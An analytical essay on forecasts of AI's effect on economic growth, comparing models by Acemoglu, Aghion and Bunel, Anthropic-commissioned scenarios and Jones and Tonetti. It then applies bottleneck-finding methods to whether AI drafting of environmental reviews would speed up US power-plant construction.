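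Unmeasured investment does lower measured growth, but only while that investment is increasing. American GDP is more than $30 trillion, so hiding one point of growth for a year would require this investment to rise by more than $300 billion. Hiding a point a year for three years would require firms to be spending over $900 billion a year more than at the start. Since most firms barely use AI, it seems plausible that unmeasured investment is hiding a few tenths of a point of growth, but not a boom. The argument also needs a date by which measured growth should rise, because without one it could be used to explain away any number of disappointing years.

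### One formula with very different inputs

Forecasters have to guess what the statistics will eventually show. Daron Acemoglu and the team of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel both published forecasts in 2024 using Hulten's rule, and the second forecast is ten times the first. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out what each put into the formula:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
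|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could do | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain a year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

Each forecast gain is the product of the first four rows. Neither forecast contains σ, so σ can't explain the tenfold difference between them. Most of the difference comes from the number of tasks AI is assumed to take over. With Acemoglu's last two inputs and their own first two, Aghion and Bunel would still forecast 4.3 percent.

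*Bridging Distant Ideas* argues for low inputs on the grounds that firms can profitably automate only some tasks and that most evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy for AI. But the first estimates of cost savings came from trials of chatbots and autocomplete, so they are probably now too low for coding. Whether they are too low for the whole economy depends on how much checking the work needs.

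Frey thinks checking will be the new bottleneck, and calls its cost the "verification tax". A search engine provided the same information as a trip to the library, but faster. AI drafts may contain errors that look right, so a firm that is responsible for the result still needs an expert to check it. In 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion with citations that AI had invented, and opposing lawyers noticed them. Frey expects productivity growth from AI to fall short of the computer boom, when output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year.

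The verification tax, the time spent checking AI's work, lowers the cost saving in the formula. If AI cuts the time to draft a document by 80 percent, but checking it takes half as long as writing it used to, the job takes 70 percent of the old time. That is a saving of 30 percent, close to Acemoglu's figure. If better tools halve the checking time, the saving rises to 55 percent, above Aghion and Bunel's. Frey's evidence that checking can cancel the gain is METR's first trial, which used early-2025 tools. METR's newer data suggest a saving. His argument is stronger in law and medicine, where somebody is accountable for mistakes, than in mathematics, where a program can check the work.

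### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, so an AI company published it, but co-author Charles Jones is known for the weak-link argument. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, which all start from the same AI use in mid-2026 but assume different paths to 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
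| Share of that work people do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP in 2030, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast. The substantial one is comparable with several forecasts from 2023. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two of these, one from Goldman Sachs, which expected 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year, and one from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, who expected 2.8.

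GDP rises by much more than TFP because better technology makes it worth building more machines. In the extreme scenario, the country has 56 percent more capital in 2030 than it would have without AI. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They justify this by noting that much of the new capital is computing equipment, which investors around the world finance and builders can install in a year or two.

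The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth even though its tasks are complements (σ = 0.5). Its TFP gain is 13.4 percent, compared with 14.4 percent under Hulten's rule, which ignores bottlenecks. So when AI spreads to less than a third of human work, bottlenecks reduce the TFP gain by only about one percentage point. They affect pay much more. Wages in office and professional work are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, while wages in other jobs, such as construction and nursing assistance, are 34 percent higher because that work is now scarce.

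Faster research contributes almost nothing to growth in the model. In the extreme scenario, it adds 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take years to accumulate. But the model leaves out the feedback loop in which research improves AI and improved AI speeds up research. Korinek and colleagues instead include any effect of that loop in the assumed productivity gains, and say their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably a lower bound. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that more than one outside economist who read a draft thought the model understated how much AI could speed up technological progress, while some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

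### Two simulations from one model

Jones and Tonetti's model includes a loop in which research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the model twice, and both runs set σ to 0.3. In the first, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across American business since 1950. In the second, machines everywhere improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry.

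In the first run, income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. In the second, faster run, growth is 6.1 percent by 2030 and 9.6 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. These numbers have changed as the work progressed. The January version had a 19 percent gain by 2060, while Jones's May slides had a 15 percent gain and, in the fast run, 13 percent growth in 2040.

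The two runs differ in how strongly the loop feeds itself, which the paper summarises in one number. Above 1, growth keeps accelerating without limit. Below 1, it settles at a steady rate. A rough formula for it is

(0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3,

where the automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The historical rate of 1.7 gives just under 1, and the computer industry's rate of about 4 gives about 2. The threshold is at 1.75, so the economy's past pace puts it almost exactly on the line. If ChatGPT's estimate were twice too high, the number would be 0.57 and growth would settle at about 1.3 percent a year. At 0.95, the paper's more exact figure for the first run, growth eventually reaches 19 percent, although the economy takes so long to get there that the next few decades look ordinary. The forecast for 2060 is therefore much safer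 than any statement about whether growth will explode.

The fast run starts with growth of 4.2 percent, well above the 2.7 percent annual growth in American business output since late 2019. It describes an economy that has already changed, so its dates would have to be later by however long the change takes.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. An economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago, and it relies on decades of data that include little from the past few years. In the model, research improves machines at all tasks together, while real companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. Coey also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, and separating ideas about AI from other ideas, so that AI could improve itself.

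The point about old data is hard to answer, since most of the industry data end in 2017. The point about directed research is weaker than it first appears. Companies were already trying to automate their most expensive tasks throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti measured, so the historical automation rate includes their successes. Digital workers would matter only if they could do tasks that machines can't do now, since the model already lets machines replace people completely within a task. Coey grants that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

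### The case for explosive growth

Some researchers, including Tom Davidson, Anton Korinek, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argue that AI could cause explosive growth by removing the limit that labour supply places on it. For most of history, extra output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and growth slowly sped up. That loop broke when families stopped having more children as they got richer. Since then, firms have been able to accumulate machines but not workers, so each extra machine has added less output. AI that could do whatever workers do would restore the loop, because firms could build more of it.

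How fast automation makes an economy grow depends on how much output each dollar of machinery produces. Suppose machines do everything, people invest a fifth of output, and a twentieth of the machines wear out each year. If it takes $2.50 of machinery to produce a dollar of output a year, roughly as it does now, the economy grows by only 3 percent a year (0.2 ÷ 2.5 − 0.05). For 30 percent growth, each dollar of machinery must produce $1.75 a year. A $50,000 AI system that did a job worth $100,000 a year would exceed that, but only while the price of the work held up. As firms installed millions of these systems, the price would fall unless buyers wanted far more of the work.

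Research is the second loop. A 2026 model by Davidson, Korinek and two colleagues, described in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, connects different fields of technology so that progress in one speeds up the others. In this model, growth can explode despite bottlenecks. Its supporters can therefore accept that tasks are complements, as long as the weak links disappear faster than they can slow the economy down. In a 2023 review of the arguments, Erdil and Besiroglu judged growth of about ten times today's rate plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence unwarranted.

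Many people in the AI industry expect very fast growth. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite forecasts of 10 to 15 percent from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, 30 percent or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an economy that doubles in a year from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. Moll and Imas also expect an explosion in what AI can do. They accept that a textbook growth model can produce double-digit growth, but they consider such growth extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

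One recommendation is to ask how much richer people will be rather than how fast the economy will grow. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Someone who considers a doubling by 2041 ambitious therefore doesn't expect double-digit growth over that period.

Moll and Imas argue that explosive growth requires five things at once:

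- automation spreads quickly through the whole economy
- people keep spending heavily on whatever machines now make
- somebody buys the output and firms invest to produce it
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain
- AI automates research and technology takes off

The second condition is a form of the Baumol effect, because if spending shifts to care, land or anything else that machines don't produce, overall growth depends more on those sectors. The fifth may be stricter than necessary, because Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth in 2030 with hardly any gain from faster research, although it assumes very capable AI from the start. The five conditions are unlikely to be independent, since rapid automation would give investors good reason to build.

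Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet is a weaker claim than the one in their article, because growth of 12 percent in 2032 would prove the article wrong without losing them the bet.

### The inputs that separate the forecasts

The speed at which tasks move from people to machines accounts for more of the disagreement than any other input. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI takes over about 27 percent of human work by 2030, almost all of it in three and a half years. That is about 8.6 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, on top of ordinary automation, compared with a historical rate of 1.7 percent in American business and 4.2 percent in the computer industry. In the substantial scenario, AI alone adds about 2.4 percent a year, before counting any new tasks that people take on.

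No economy in these estimates has automated at 8.6 percent a year, and the historical rate slowed slightly after 2000. But past machines each did a few tasks, while one AI model can do many, so a company that has learned to use it for one task can try it on the next without buying a different machine. The evidence from software firms favours caution for now, because their coding sped up greatly within a year or two but their finished work rose much less.

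Forecasters also make different assumptions about physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robots, while the fast run of Jones and Tonetti assumes that all machines improve like computers. Cognitive jobs account for about 37 percent of national income. If machines did all of that work at infinite productivity and the workers they replaced all moved to equally useful jobs, the earlier formula gives an economy about 2.6 times as large at σ = 0.5, not counting extra investment. Spread over 15 years, that adds about 6 percentage points a year to growth. Without robots, growth of 10 percent could last for several years but hardly for decades.

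The supply of capital deserves more weight than it gets in the public debate. Over half of the extra GDP in the extreme scenario depends on building machines much faster than the country usually does. The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 showed that investors can become less willing to pay for the machines.

Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3 in both their slow and fast runs, and Anthropic sets it to 0.5 in all three of its scenarios, so σ doesn't explain the differences within either set of forecasts. Its exact value matters mainly once machines do most of the work. Until then, two forecasters could agree on σ and still disagree by 13 percentage points about growth in 2030. Almost all of the divergence between Anthropic's scenarios comes after 2027, so productivity figures from 2026 can't show which scenario is right.

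## How to find the binding constraint before making a prediction

Forecasting a whole economy requires guessing how quickly machines will take over thousands of tasks. A claim about a single process is easier to check in advance, because the process has fewer steps and somebody often has data on them. Six methods can help, and a recent claim about AI illustrates each.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. OpenAI (2026) reported a test in which AI agents drafted sections of these reviews. Nineteen experts judged that the agents could save up to about 15 percent of drafting time. OpenAI then predicted that the average time to approval would eventually fall "from months to weeks," letting developers build power plants, power lines and other projects sooner.

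### A ceiling from time and cost shares

Amdahl's law gives a quick upper limit on how much automating a step can speed up a process, and it needs only the lengths of the step and the whole process. According to the American Public Power Association, a US power plant takes more than five years from requesting a grid connection to starting up. For environmental impact statements, the most thorough kind of environmental review, agencies took a median of 2.2 years on those they finished in 2024, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025).

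The table applies these figures to a plant that takes 60 months and needs a full statement. It assumes that writing takes half of the review time, which is a guess because agencies don't publish the breakdown.

| What AI saves | Months saved, at most | Speed-up, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent of the writing | 2 | 1.03 |
| All of the writing | 13 | 1.28 |
| The whole review | 26 | 1.76 |

Even if writing took up all 26 months, a 15 percent saving would be less than four months. Most projects have less to gain. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) found that 91 percent of energy-related federal actions are excluded from the fuller kinds of review. That figure includes many small actions, so a large plant is more likely to need a full statement than the figure suggests.

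Approval within weeks would also require agencies to decide faster. They took a median of 2.8 months to issue a decision after publishing the finished statement, although the rules required a wait of only 30 days and little was left to draft.

These ceilings are too high if the review overlaps with other steps, because the project may have to wait for those anyway. They can be too low if cheaper drafting leads developers to propose more projects. The same calculation works for money, but a cost share can badly understate the importance of a step that is cheap and slow. A review costs little compared with a power plant, for example, yet it can delay the whole investment.

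### Queues

Work piles up in front of a step that can't keep pace. Eliyahu Goldratt made this the basis of his theory of constraints, which he presented in *The Goal* (1984), a novel about a failing factory. Its manager finds the bottlenecks by walking round the plant and looking for the machines with the most unfinished parts in front of them. Goldratt's procedure is to find the constraint, get as much out of it as possible, run the other steps at its pace, and then add capacity to it. After that the manager has to look again, because the constraint has probably moved.

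Little's law can be used to estimate waiting time from the size of a backlog. John Little proved in 1961 that the average number of items in a process equals the rate at which they pass through it multiplied by the average time each one spends there. Suppose a permit office finishes 20 applications a week and has 600 open, with 480 waiting for a site inspection and 120 with the writers. The average application spends 24 weeks waiting for an inspection and 6 weeks with the writers. The manager can work this out by counting folders, without tracking individual applications. Software that did all the writing would save 6 weeks out of 30.

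The same law gives a rough count of the federal reviews under way. Agencies finished 1,903 full statements from 2010 to 2024, or about 127 a year. The average one took about four years from start to decision, which is longer than the median because a few took more than ten. So agencies have roughly 500 in progress at a time, for every kind of project from highways to forest plans. By contrast, *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) counted about 10,300 plants and batteries waiting for a grid connection at the end of 2024, with nearly twice the combined capacity of all existing American power plants.

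A long queue can be misleading, though, because many of the items in it may be withdrawn. Of the capacity that joined the grid queues between 2000 and 2019, developers had built 13 percent by the end of 2024 and had withdrawn 77 percent. Some queues come from a legal waiting period, which more staff would not shorten. A severe constraint may also have no queue if it discourages people from applying.

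### Prices and behaviour

Economists who advise poor countries have a similar problem, since a country may need better roads, schools, banks and courts at once. In *Growth Diagnostics* (2005), Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco advised governments to look for the obstacle whose removal would raise growth most. When private investment is low, they check whether finance is too expensive or returns are too low. In Brazil, firms were willing to borrow at very high interest rates, which suggested that finance was scarce. In El Salvador, interest rates were low and firms still invested little, so more finance would have done little to raise investment.

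The interest rate is a clue to an input's shadow price, which is how much the outcome would improve with one more unit of that input. At the invented insurer, where assessment is the bottleneck, the shadow price of being able to assess one more claim a day is the value of a settled claim. The shadow price of being able to register one more claim is zero, however much the company pays its intake staff, because it would not lead to any more settled claims.

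Shadow prices are often hard to observe, so a 2008 handbook by Hausmann, Bailey Klinger and Rodrigo Wagner adds three other signs of a binding constraint. People should be trying to get around the constraint, and the outcome should have moved when it eased or tightened in the past. Those who need little of the scarce input should be doing better than those who need a lot, just as camels do better than hippos in a desert.

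For power plants, several of these signs point to the grid as the binding constraint. Rand and colleagues report that limited transmission capacity has led to high charges for upgrading the network, which contribute to withdrawals. Three grid operators have opened temporary fast tracks for plants they need for reliability. The camel test counts against the environmental statement as the main obstacle, because the typical plant in the grid data probably never needed a full statement and still took about five years.

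But many of those plants needed state or county permits, and AI could help write those applications too. Behaviour is also an imperfect guide, because people get round the obstacles that are easiest to avoid, which may not be the ones that hold them back most.

### Whether easing the step has helped before

If a step has already become much easier, its history shows whether the outcome changed as a result. Drug companies learned to screen molecules far faster but got fewer new medicines per dollar. Environmental reviews have a shorter history of steps becoming easier.

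According to the R Street Institute (2021), the median full statement shrank from 490 pages in 2016 to 312 in 2019. But the median review took 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019, compared with 3.5 years for those finished from 2013 to 2016. This suggests that writing was not the slow part, although agencies may have moved material into appendices, so the amount of writing may have fallen by less than the page counts imply.

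Reviews sped up after 2019, and by 2024 the median was 2.2 years, but plants did not start up any sooner. The typical plant that opened in 2015 had requested its grid connection 36 months earlier, compared with 55 months for the typical plant that opened in 2024. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of those plants would not have needed a full statement.

Texas shows what may happen when the grid step is easier. Its grid operator lets a plant connect without waiting for upgrades to the wider network, and cuts the plant's output when the lines are full. Requests there took about 23 months on average to reach a signed agreement, compared with 35 months for a similar service elsewhere. Developers built 22 percent of the capacity they requested in Texas between 2000 and 2019, compared with 13 percent nationally. The connection rule can't be the whole explanation, because in other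 regions requests for the similar service moved no faster than standard ones.

A record of little change can also mislead a forecaster, as it would have for electric motors before owners redesigned their factories. It shows what easing a step did under the old arrangement, so the forecaster still has to ask whether somebody is about to change that arrangement.

### Varying one stage at a time

The drug-development calculation singled out phase 2 by comparing the results of improving each stage by the same percentage. A forecaster with a rough schedule can do the same for a power plant.

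Suppose the grid operator takes 36 months to study a request and sign an agreement. The environmental review and decision take 29 months and begin at the same time. Once both are complete, the developer needs 24 months to buy equipment and build.

| What changes | Months until the plant starts up |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Writing takes 15 percent less time | 60 |
| Review and decision take 20 percent less time | 60 |
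| Buying and building take 20 percent less time | 55 |
| Grid studies take 20 percent less time | 53 |
| All three stages take 20 percent less time | 48 |

Faster reviews don't shorten the project here because the finished review would wait for the grid agreement. This depends heavily on the two stages overlapping. If the developer won't pay for a review until the grid operator has set its terms, the stages follow one another and the project takes 89 months. Each month cut from the review then shortens the project by a month, though the 15 percent saving in writing is still only 2 months.

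Real projects probably include both patterns. In a limited sample, Rand and colleagues found that plants completed in 2024 took a median of 35 months to start up after signing a grid agreement. They attribute California's especially long delay largely to the need to find buyers for the power, get permits, and wait for transmission lines to be finished.

The same percentage cut is also harder to achieve in some steps than in others. Cutting drafting time by 20 percent may require a software subscription, while cutting construction time by 20 percent may require new factories for electrical equipment. The table shows where an improvement would matter, but the forecaster has to judge separately how likely that improvement is.

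### Pass-through in a pilot

The most direct way to find the binding constraint is to try the tool on some cases and see how much of the gain reaches the headline outcome. The permitting tests so far cover only the writing. OpenAI notes that its drafting tasks were well specified and came with the relevant material, unlike real permitting decisions. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026), from OpenAI's partner in the test, adds that the systems still need human oversight.

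A test in nuclear licensing found a much larger gain in writing speed. The Department of Energy reported that an AI tool produced a 208-page licensing document in one day, a job that would usually take a team four to six weeks. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the document was one chapter of an application and that an expert judged it to be first-draft quality. The comparison therefore leaves out the time people would spend correcting the draft and the regulator's review.

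A better pilot would use the tool on a random half of a set of similar reviews and record when the agency reached each decision. If drafting time fell by 15 percent and total review time by 3 percent, the pass-through would be 0.2. Full statements are a poor choice because agencies finish few of them and the time they take varies from under a year to more than a decade. Environmental assessments, the middle level of review, are shorter and more common. Those that the Department of Transportation began and finished between 2021 and 2023 averaged 9.6 months, so a pilot could produce results within two years.

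Even a good pilot measures a tool's effect while few people have it. Once every agency drafts with AI, opponents may use AI to write longer objections, which officials then have to answer. Courts have already seen a similar rise in paperwork from people without lawyers. A pilot can also make a tool look useless when another step currently hides its benefit, as in the plant whose review waits for the grid.

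### The likely constraint, and what would change the verdict

On this evidence, AI drafting will save some officials' time but won't get power plants built much faster. The grid is the most likely binding constraint for a typical plant. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, also concludes from its own review of the research that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay.

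The constraint on connecting new power plants to the grid could be slow studies or too few lines. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that the grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy have used AI to streamline parts of the connection process. That should bring plants into service sooner if slow studies are the constraint, but if there are too few lines, developers will mainly learn sooner that a connection is too expensive.

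The conclusion is less certain for a long power line across federal land, which is more likely to need a full statement. If the line takes ten years and AI removes all 13 months of writing, the project is at most 1.12 times as fast.

Lawsuits can add years after an approval. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, found that appeals-court cases decided between 2013 and 2022 ended an average of 4.2 years after the agency had published its review. Hurried reviews might attract more lawsuits. The R Street Institute found that agencies with short review times, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to face litigation as other agencies. If one project in ten faces a lawsuit and each lawsuit causes a 24-month delay, multiplying that risk by 1.4 would add about one month to the average delay, half of what the faster drafting saved. But the Forest Service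 may be sued more often because its decisions are unusually contentious, and careful use of AI could make reviews harder to challenge.

That history may soon be out of date. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a broad permitting law (Geman, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, 2026). Opponents now have 150 days to sue over a review instead of six years (Joule Post, *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days*, 2026). A court that finds a flaw can send the review back for correction but can no longer cancel the approval. Agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, so the effects will take time to appear.

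Drafting would look more important if time records showed that agencies spend most of a review writing, if evidence showed that developers usually wait for a grid agreement before they begin the review, or if the grid queue became much shorter. There are early signs that the queue is shortening. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) puts the median wait at 4.8 years for plants that started up in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 years. A pilot in which AI brought decisions forward by months would be stronger evidence than any of these.

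### How the methods mislead

Each method describes the process as it is now, so its answer goes out of date when a different step becomes the constraint. Suppose a reform halves the grid studies in the 60-month example, from 36 months to 18. The plant now starts up after 53 months, because the review takes longer than the grid studies. Software that does all the writing now saves 11 months, though it would have saved nothing before the reform. Forecasters should therefore state which constraint they assume and what would remove it.

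A list of steps also leaves out any route that avoids them. Banks that studied how tellers spent their time would not have foreseen phone banking. In a small example, the new permitting law doubles the life of nationwide Clean Water Act permits from five years to ten, which removes half of the renewals without speeding up any of them. To look for such routes, a forecaster can ask what a step is for and whether anything else could serve the same purpose. A network upgrade is meant to keep lines from overloading, which Texas does partly by reducing plants' output.

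When several constraints bind at once, testing them one at a time can suggest that none matters. If the grid studies and the review run in parallel and both take 29 months, speeding up only one saves no time, while cutting both by 20 percent saves almost 6 months. Power plants also need land, equipment, finance and buyers. The new law seems to reflect this range of constraints. The Institute for Progress's *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) lists measures in the original bill on transmission between regions, grid queues, lawsuits, water permits and more.

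The most serious limitation concerns AI that improves every step together. In the 60-month example, suppose AI cuts both the grid studies and the review to a tenth of their length. The plant then takes about 28 months, which is 2.2 times as fast. If construction time also halves, the plant takes about 16 months, or 3.8 times as fast. Tests of drafting software could not have predicted this, because AI that speeds up every step is a different technology. Anyone who uses a bottleneck argument against AI in general has to show that some step will stay slow, not just that the step AI does today is unimportant.

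### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei of Anthropic raised the same issue in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In economics, the marginal returns to labour or land are the extra output from one more worker or hectare. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei suggested asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. The limits he lists include the speed of the outside world, missing data, the inherent unpredictability of some systems, constraints imposed by people, and the laws of physics.

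This is close to the shadow price of intelligence, but the six methods apply to one task in an existing process, while Amodei considers an input that could improve every task. He also argues that intelligence gradually gets around limits that look fixed at first, for example through experiments designed to need less data. On that basis he predicted that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

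Amodei's idea is a useful correction to a list of today's bottlenecks, but he doesn't explain how to measure the returns to intelligence or estimate how long a limit will last. Past experience with human experts offers a rough test. If doubling the number of skilled people working on a step would hardly speed it up, more intelligence of the same kind probably won't either, though a much more capable AI might find a way round the limit that no number of people would.

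Amodei was less confident about economic development than about inventing technologies, because economies involve more constraints imposed by people. Permitting has many of these constraints. Texas has connected power plants faster than most other regions for years, and engineers elsewhere can see how it does so. The slower regions therefore seem to lack something other than knowledge, such as agreement on who should pay for new lines or bear the risk when the grid is full.
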